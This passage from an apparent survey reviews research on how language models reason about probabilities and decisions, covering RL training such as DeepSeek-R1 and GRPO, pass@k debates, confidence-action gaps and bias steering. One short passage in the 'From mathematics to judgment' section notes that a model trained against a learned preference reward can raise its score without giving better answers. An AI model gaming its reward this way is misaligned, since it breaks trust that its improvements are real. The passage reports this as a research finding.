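Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much of the loss from a bad decision comes from a wrong belief. Let $p^*$ be the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the model's estimate. Let $a^*$ and $a^{\hat{p}}$ be the best actions under each, and let $\hat{a}$ be the action the model takes. If $L(a, p)$ is the expected loss of action $a$ at probability $p$, then:

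$$\underbrace{L(\hat{a},p^*) - L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{total avoidable loss}} = \underbrace{L(a^{\hat{p}},p^*) - L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{from the belief}} + \underbrace{L(\hat{a},p^*) - L(a^{\hat{p}},p^*)}_{\text{from acting on it}}$$

In the dropout problem, suppose the true risk is 15% but the model estimates 5%. Doing nothing would be the better option at 5%, but its true expected loss is 150, compared with 85 for support. The error in the belief therefore adds 65 to the expected loss. If the model recommends support anyway, it makes the right decision despite its belief, so the second part is −65 and the total is zero.

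The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on simulated hail forecasts and clinical notes. Because they knew how the data was generated, they could reward the model for matching the true probability, which is impossible for most real cases. The table shows how much each reward changed the loss, in percentage points of the largest possible loss, when the model gave its estimate and its decision in separate conversations.

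| What the reward was for | Hail: loss from beliefs | Hail: total loss | Clinical: loss from beliefs | Clinical: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −12.5 | −2.4 | −7.9 | −2.5 |
| Good decisions | −2.0 | −18.4 | −3.5 | −18.0 |
| Both, on separate examples | −13.6 | −15.9 | −6.9 | −15.3 |

Training a model only for accurate probabilities or only for good decisions barely improved the other, but rewarding both improved both. The model trained only on decisions seems to have learned which action suits each situation without learning a probability it could report.

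A simple prompt made the model's decisions more consistent with its beliefs. When the researchers asked for the probability first and the decision later in the same conversation, even the untrained model made better decisions, although its probabilities were no more accurate. With this prompt, training for accurate probabilities reduced the total loss on hail by 11.1 points instead of 2.4.

### Larger and newer models

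Sun and colleagues also tested larger models without training them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model saw a table of past cases and had to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case, then make a decision with stated costs. With reasoning on, these three models made no costly errors when cases had at most one feature.

With five features, their losses were about 2% of the maximum. This may overstate their errors, because the researchers calculated the true probability from a rule they didn't give the models. When they instead used the frequency among exactly matching past cases, GPT-5.5's loss fell to about zero. With three features, reasoning reduced GPT-5.5's loss from 2.9% to 0.5%.

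None of these studies trained a model with more than 9 billion weights. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their method would help larger models or reasoning models. All the models they tried on the flight task, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. A current model that can run code could list all 624 sets of preferences and do the Bayesian assistant's calculation exactly. Training may help more on problems like the shopping task, where nobody can list the possibilities in advance.

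## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or bring out what the model already had?

Reinforcement learning can turn a model that rarely solves hard mathematics problems into one that usually does. In most experiments, the original model could already find the right answers if it had enough attempts, so the training mainly made those answers more likely. Some experiments from 2026 suggest that training can also enable a model to solve problems that the original could not, even with many attempts. Outside mathematics and programming, reasoning models do very well on some tests of rational choice and no better than ordinary models on others.

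### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was given no worked solutions during this training. It was prompted to reason before answering but not told how.

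In each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. A program scored every attempt for being correct and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The algorithm, GRPO, then compared each attempt with the others on the same question. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

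Training makes the tokens in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

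Dividing by the standard deviation is the same rescaling that led Turtel and colleagues' forecasting model to exaggerate. It doesn't cause that problem here because whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right doesn't depend on luck, whereas a reckless forecast can score better than a good one by luck.

The training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

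The model's original training data may have included this kind of reasoning. Guo and colleagues note that the data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. They believe that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power can bring it out.

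DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the final DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added supervised fine-tuning on more readable examples and further reinforcement learning, part of which rewarded answers that another model judged helpful. These later stages changed how helpful the answers seemed far more than how often they were right. They raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model grades how helpful the answers are, from 24.7 to 87.6. AIME accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions fell from 75.8% to 71.5%.

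Guo and colleagues also found that few-shot examples consistently lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance. They advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the answer format. Pushkin and colleagues saw the same effect in Mathstral, which did best with only the problem in its prompt.

### Giving the base model more attempts

A model that fails on its first attempt may still be able to solve the problem occasionally. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in a single attempt, then

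$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In a made-up example, a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Afterwards, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

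The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, but the original one solves more of the test if it gets 128.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of difficult quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised average accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

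More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right number. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the answer by correct reasoning.

*Distillation* means fine-tuning a model on reasoning written by a stronger one. Unlike the model trained with reinforcement learning, the distilled model in Yue and colleagues' comparison beat its base model at every number of attempts. A stronger model's solutions can contain methods that the weaker model would not have produced, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can only draw on the weaker model's own attempts.

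*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. After reinforcement learning, a small model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong when it always picked the most probable next token. With random sampling, the base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts.

### Better answers without training

If training mostly makes good answers more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, took the fourth power of each complete response's probability and rescaled the results to sum to 1, so a response twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable.

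A simpler method is to lower the *temperature* setting, which makes the most probable next tokens even more probable. This can give a different result because it works on one token at a time. Suppose one opening word leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to two solutions with a probability of 30% each. A low temperature favours the second opening word, because 60% is more than 40%. Raising the probabilities of complete solutions to the fourth power favours the first, because $0.4^4$ is more than twice $0.3^4$.

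No one can list every possible response, so Karan and Du's program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer from a random point. It keeps or rejects each new version based on its probability under the base model, without checking whether the answer is correct. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
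|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Most of the gain came from lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation. Karan and Du's method added about 6 points on each test and generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on the mathematics problems. A later version, *Power-SMC* (2026), reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

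On harder problems, the method is no longer a substitute for training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried it on AIME problems with two Qwen3 base models and found no consistent gain. With the smaller model, it raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This figure is lower than in Karan and Du's study partly because Zhang and colleagues used sampling at a fairly low temperature as their baseline.

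### Learning when to check and when to backtrack

A model's behavior before reinforcement learning strongly affects what it gains from the training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small models on the number game Countdown. In one puzzle, the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 must be combined to make 32, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After the same training, Qwen-2.5-3B scored about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

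Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. After Llama was fine-tuned on solutions that showed these habits, reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen's level. Solutions with wrong final answers worked just as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits, but filler text of the same length did not help. Llama had to backtrack some of the time before reinforcement learning could reward the backtracking that led to correct answers.

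In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model can already do the separate steps of reasoning. They built hybrid models in which the base model writes the text. Whenever the base model and its trained version would choose different next tokens, a program uses the trained model's internal numbers to select the next kind of step, such as checking a result, and shifts the base model's internal numbers towards it.

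For models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics between the base model and the trained one, compared with only 11% for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones.

This may overstate what the base models could do. The researchers developed the nudges by making the base model imitate the trained model's next tokens, so the nudges could contain some of what training added. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) also reports that nudges towards backtracking worked in a reasoning model but not in its base model.

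Zhang and colleagues combined a base model and its trained version more directly. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write each response but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered about 90% of the gain from training. They also tried to imitate the trained model's style with simple rules. The table shows average accuracy on 120 AIME problems.

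| What wrote the response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token where they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model begins its responses with "Alright" and writes "Wait" about six times in each. Starting the base model's responses with "Alright" recovered a third of the gain from training, but forcing it to write "Wait" cut its accuracy by more than half. When the researchers inserted "Wait" wherever the base model assigned it a high probability as the next word, every response with six or more insertions was wrong.

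In one successful response, the base model added 404 and 405 to get 809. The next word, "Wait", came from the trained model and led to a check for double counting, which is useful there but would be a distraction after most sums. In the successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined, opening words and pauses such as "Wait" together made up only 2.6% of the replacements. About three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, so there was no short list of phrases to copy.

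Prompting the model to check carefully lets it choose where to check, so this may do less harm than forcing the word. But the base model is also worse at choosing where.

### Can training reach new problems?

Reinforcement learning may enable a model to solve new problems even when the base model solves more in total after many attempts, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of these problems but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

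They blame the losses on continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, $p$ is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. On two sets of difficult problems, extending training from 5 to 20 passes over the data raised average accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

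When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO gives no training signal on such problems, because every attempt gets the same score. Their algorithm instead makes each wrong attempt less probable, which shifts probability to other approaches.

No number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, though very rarely.

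Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got larger gains by combining reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them. They then used reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new methods may have come from the stronger model's solutions, so the result supports combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning more than it supports reinforcement learning alone.

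Longer training may also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the early gains came mostly from putting answers in the required format. After progress seemed to have stopped, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient scoring, which the study counts as a modest but real gain in reasoning. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which long, carefully controlled training expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

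A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that both sides can be right about different problems. Training makes success more frequent on problems the base model can already solve, and may add new abilities on problems near the limit of what it can do. The experiments in this dispute trained models with at most 32 billion weights, and most had 8 billion or fewer, so they are weak evidence about much larger models trained for much longer.

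### Why frequent success matters

For most users, a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts is not much better than one that can't solve it at all, because they may have no way to recognize the right answer. Pass@k measures what a model could do for someone with a perfect way to check its answers.

A user who has no way to check answers can take the most common of several, but this works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. On the AIME problems, which are hard, Zhang and colleagues found that the most common of 16 answers from the base model was right 16.7% of the time, still below the trained model's 19.3% with a single answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the trained model raised its score to 25.8%.

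Training can therefore be very useful even if it adds no new ability. Yue and colleagues found that training increased the number of problems a model solved on nearly every attempt. A prompt can raise average accuracy without increasing that number, as "Think step by step" did for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The training also increased the number of problems that the model never solved. Someone who asks for medical or financial advice and gets one answer should usually accept that trade-off. A programmer with automatic tests might not, because a computer can try hundreds of solutions and keep one that passes.

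### From mathematics to judgment

This kind of reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to check answers, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is hard to build for tasks such as writing. If a learned model of people's preferences supplies the reward instead, the model in training can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. They found that longer training with such a reward could lead to this problem, so they used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

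Rational judgment includes both kinds of task. In the dropout problem, a program can check the choice but not the estimate of the risk.

Reasoning models have done best on problems that include all the information needed to calculate the answer, as in Lu and colleagues' economic games and Sun and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.5.

The results are less impressive on tests of cognitive bias. The reasoning model o4-mini did no better than the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 on Knipper and colleagues' scenarios, and longer thinking did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's experiments.

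This may be because an irrelevant number that has already influenced an estimate won't necessarily look like an error when the model reviews its steps. However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since most involve models that also differ in size and other training.

Broad benchmarks can hide such differences. Zhou and colleagues combined tests from psychology, economics and other fields and found that language models were fairly rational overall. Larger models did better, and models generally did better on realistic scenarios than on abstract ones. They tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Vicuna, which are all now old.

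Some of the benchmark's scores come from questionnaires designed for people, such as one about how much a person enjoys thinking. A model can score high on these by describing itself as thoughtful, whether or not it reasons well. Cooperating also lowers the score in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but raises it in one that repeats indefinitely. Both rules are defensible, but a model that always cooperates would do badly on the first game and well on the second even if it understood neither.

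### When reasoning models miss a hidden rule

Reasoning models did clearly worse than ordinary ones at working out the rules of games from records of play. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games. Some of the rules were standard, and the researchers had invented others. In one version of poker, for instance, five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind.

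The study compared four ordinary models with four reasoning models, including o3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Most models identified the standard rules more than 90% of the time. On one invented chess rule, ordinary models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. The gaps were similar in the other games.

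In a poker example, GPT-4o guessed that the special hands involved prime numbers. The reasoning model o3 ran for more than two and a half minutes and concluded that hands with more distinct cards win. It had adopted a wrong idea early and based the rest of its explanation on it.

Jin and colleagues describe this process with a simple equation. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the model's belief and the truth after step $k$. Let $\gamma$ be how far each step moves the belief, $\alpha$ how relevant the step is (from −1 to 1), and $\varepsilon$ a random error:

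$$e_k = (1-\gamma\alpha)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma\varepsilon$$

Ignoring the random error, a fully relevant step with $\gamma = 0.5$ reduces a distance of 10 to 5. A misleading step with $\alpha = -0.5$ increases it to 12.5. Even relevant steps add some random error, so under the study's assumptions there is an ideal number of steps, after which more reasoning does more harm than good. The equation illustrates how a long chain of reasoning can go wrong, but real reasoning may not follow it.

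The comparison favours the ordinary models on size, because three of the four reasoning models were small or "mini" versions, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. Size can't explain the whole gap, since o3 also did worse than GPT-4o. GPT-4o also graded whether each proposed rule, including its own, matched the real one.

All eight models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Jin and colleagues also improved accuracy without retraining by instructing the models to break up the problem, solve each part and summarize the answer. With such instructions and a 1,000-token limit, o3 worked out that hands made up of prime numbers beat three of a kind.

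## Why do instructions to be rational fall short?

Instructions to be rational may fall short for at least four reasons, and more than one can apply to the same model. An instruction may change the style of an answer without changing the calculation behind it. A model may estimate a probability correctly but not act on it. The bias may come from the model's weights, which a prompt can't change. Or the instruction may be bad advice, because it discourages a useful shortcut or names an error without explaining how to avoid it.

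Researchers have directly tested whether models act on their beliefs and whether biases come from training, with mixed results. The explanations about style and bad advice fit many of the prompting experiments but are still mostly conjecture.

### Sounding rational

Passages about a "rational investor" in a model's training text are probably more confident and analytical than average, but they aren't always correct. If an instruction to be rational mainly selects this style, it should change the model's tone more than its answers. A less rational role should have a similar effect in the opposite direction.

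The results of Bini and colleagues' two role prompts fit both predictions. The rational-investor prompt changed stated confidence more than choices, and the retail-investor prompt moved preferences the opposite way.

Huang and colleagues got an unplanned result in *CogBias* when they trained probes on a model's internal numbers to distinguish prompts that contained only a biasing detail from prompts that also contained a debiasing instruction. Accuracy was above 99%, but the researchers found that the probes were detecting the instruction rather than the bias. The probes could do this even in early layers, where the model has processed little of the prompt's meaning. An instruction can therefore be easy to detect inside a model without making its answer any less biased.

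The main evidence against this explanation is that "Let's think step by step" is also an instruction about style, yet it greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic. A style may therefore help only when writing in it involves working through part of the calculation. To test this, researchers would have to vary the rational tone and the written calculation separately, which none of these experiments did.

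### Believing one thing and doing another

If a model has the right belief but fails to act on it, we should see good probability estimates and choices that do not follow from them. A program that applies the right rule to the same estimates should also make better choices than the model.

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found this pattern in an investment game. In each of six rounds, a model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. The model didn't know which kind it had, but it saw the stock's result after every round. If the stock has gained $k$ times in $n$ rounds, and both kinds were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

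$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1+3^{\,n-2k}}$$

If $p$ is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is $10p - 5$ dollars, so it beats the bond only when $p$ is above 80%. One gain raises $p$ to only 75%, but two in a row raise it to 90%. A player who maximized expected winnings would choose the stock in about 21% of rounds, but the eight GPT models in the study chose it in 46%.

Before each choice, the model looked at an image and described the memories it brought to mind. The instructions said the image was unrelated to the investment, but models still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones. Their stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the Bayesian answer. The effect persisted when Zheng told the models to base their choices on their own estimates, even though following those estimates would have earned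 them more. GPT-5 series models were less affected.

The order of the questions may explain part of this gap. The model made its choice soon after seeing the image, but it was asked for the probability only after it had also seen the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, the image affected the estimates too.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap in bets on real events. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of each event, then showed them a market price and asked them to bet. Most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. But on real events, no model bet on the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it in most cases.

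A model can reasonably treat the market price as evidence and revise its estimate, but that doesn't explain betting on the other side. If a model's estimate is 70% and the market's is 40%, "yes" is still the better bet after the model moves to 50%. The bets weren't random either. Each model usually chose the same side when the researchers changed how it should value money, so something other than the stated probability seems to have guided its bets.

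In another test, the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended the answers they were confident about and gave up the doubtful ones. Prompts helped somewhat. Telling open models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about others improved their consistency by 0.06 or 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Asking them to state their confidence with each answer improved it by 0.01 or 0.19.

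### When a wrong answer is costly

A prompt had much less effect in Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* The researchers gave ten models difficult questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer scored zero. By the same cut-off rule as in the dropout problem, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

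The models kept answering almost every question, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, but at penalties of 10 or more its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

When a program applied the threshold to the same stated confidences, every model's score on this test improved, as expected if the explanation is right. But the models were so overconfident that, even with the threshold applied perfectly, all ten scored below zero, the score for declining every question. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 points.

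On hard questions, a model's belief about its own accuracy is often wrong. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on difficult tests, but underconfident on easy ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that all the models tested were overconfident about their own chances of completing a task.

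### Actions can contain more information than stated beliefs

A model's action can also be better than its stated belief. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision.

Suppose a model estimates that two patients each have a 30% risk of being ill but diagnoses only one of them. If the 30% reflects everything the model has worked out about their risk, the diagnosed patient should be no more likely to be ill than the other. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than other patients with the same stated risk, the model used information that its stated probability left out. This test requires no assumptions about how the model weighs different mistakes.

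All 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks failed the test, to varying degrees. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The stronger models' stated beliefs were therefore incomplete but still useful summaries.

These results make it harder to say what a model's "real" belief is. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their methods of measuring confidence may have caused part of the gap. Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that researchers need a standard for how beliefs and actions should fit together, because any behaviour can look rational if we assume the model has strange enough beliefs and preferences.

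### Evidence that confidence does guide choices

Models make at least some use of their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. A model's confidence the first time predicted whether it would abstain the second time. For GPT-4o, confidence was a much better predictor than question difficulty.

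The researchers then changed the confidence signal directly. They recorded Gemma 3 27B's internal numbers on questions where it was more or less confident and calculated the average difference between the two. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest, so confidence helped cause its decision about whether to abstain.

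The models could also follow an explicit rule to abstain below a stated level of confidence, such as 70%. But how often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the wording. With the original prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, it abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

Wang and colleagues' models may have done worse because they were told the penalty and had to work out the threshold themselves. The two studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them doesn't prove this explanation. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found only a weak link between confidence and choice when models were given misleading information that conflicted with what they already knew. Six of the eight models were somewhat more likely to follow the misleading information when they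 were less confident, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.23 in absolute value. Claude showed no detectable relationship.

### Biases from training

If biases lie in the weights, they should change with training, and models with the same original training should have similar biases even after different fine-tuning.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared models before and after *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. Some of the tuned models had also learned from human feedback. The researchers tested three biases:

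- The *certainty effect* is a preference for a sure outcome over a risky one with a higher expected value, such as a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000.
- *Belief bias* means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion but is not a valid argument.
- The *decoy effect* occurs when adding a clearly worse product makes a similar but better one more popular.

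The score is the share of answers that fit the bias when its trigger is present, minus the share when the trigger is absent. If a model picks an option 90% of the time when its payoff is certain, and picks the equivalent option 70% of the time when both options are risky, the model's score is 0.20.

| Bias | GPT-3, before and after | T5, before and after | Mistral 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
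| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

Tuning increased the certainty effect and belief bias in all three families of models, while the decoy results were mixed. A model that picks options at random scores zero because the trigger doesn't affect it, so a score near zero does not show that the original models were rational. Some of the increase could arise because tuned models' answers depend more on the question's content.

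Tuning might create these biases or bring out tendencies already there. To test which, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned two versions each of OLMo-7B and T5-11B, one on the model's own instruction data and one on the other model's. They repeated the training three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases.

Models that shared their original training had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets. Random variation in training had a smaller effect.

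Tuning still changed some biases substantially, and not always for the worse. OLMo's original tuning moved its certainty effect from 0.00 to −0.13, away from the human pattern, but raised its belief bias on invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53. The study suggests that original training largely determines which biases a model is prone to, and that tuning affects how strongly they appear. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the text they learned from may not be the only cause of their different biases.

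### Looking for bias inside a model

If developers can recognize a bias inside a model, they might be able to remove it without retraining. Huang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

After finding that their first probes detected only the debiasing instruction, the researchers rewrote the prompts so that both versions gave advice about the same heuristic. One encouraged the model to rely on it, and the other discouraged the model from doing so. New probes distinguished the two versions 97.8% of the time. But the researchers had labelled the data by prompt, not by whether the model's answer was biased, so the probes may have detected the different advice rather than the bias itself. Probes trained on one model also did no better than chance on the other model.

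The researchers then averaged the difference in internal numbers between the two versions to get a direction, $\mathbf{v}$, and subtracted it from the model's internal numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, as the model answered:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of this *steering*. With the best settings, steering reduced bias scores by 26% to 32%. Llama lost less than 1 percentage point on average across 25 tests of general ability. Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against judgment biases and 10.8 points when steered against information-processing biases, but about 1 point or less when steered against social or response biases.

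A control experiment weakens the case that the learned directions target the source of the biases. Steering the model in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Steering may therefore have reduced the bias scores largely by disturbing the model in a general way.

The training experiments show that biases depend on the weights, at least in small and mostly old models. They don't rule out that a prompt could overcome those biases, and the steering experiments don't show where in the model the biases lie.

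### Bad advice in the prompt

A heuristic is a shortcut that often works. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that heuristics work well in environments that suit them and cause errors mainly in others. If they are right, telling a model to stop using a heuristic should improve its answers to questions where it misleads and worsen its answers to questions where it works.

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to 80 of 100 questions, and a model that ignores it has to guess between two options. If a warning makes the model ignore the shortcut completely, it will get about 50 questions right instead of 80. But a test containing only the 20 questions where the shortcut fails would show an improvement, from 0 right to about 10.

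A warning against bias can go too far. One of Huang and colleagues' debiasing prompts includes the statement that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance". This could stop a model from giving too much weight to one vivid failure. But a model that took it literally would also ignore base rates, which come from prior examples of similar situations. In Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting study, advising the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events was among the most promising prompting strategies.

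Some debiasing instructions may have backfired because their warnings were too broad, but those experiments didn't test this explanation. To test it, researchers would need to give the same warning on matched questions, including some where the heuristic it targets helps and some where it hurts.

A correct warning can also be useless if the model doesn't know what to do instead. The instruction "Use your confidence" did little for the models Wang and colleagues tested, while the models Kumaran and colleagues tested could follow a rule that gave them the threshold. The four-step procedure for expected utility and the Bayesian forecasting prompt also supplied methods but didn't help, so the method may have to be easy for the model to carry out. No experiment has compared a warning, a hard method and an easy method on the same questions.

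### Why training can do more, for better or worse

A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged. If the model's confidence has little influence on its choices, telling it to use its confidence may not strengthen that influence. Training can strengthen it by adjusting the weights that contributed to a wrong choice, even if nobody knows which weights those were. In Yamin and colleagues' decision tests, small models kept contradicting their own stated probabilities even when their prompts spelled out the calculation. This may be why fine-tuning helped them.

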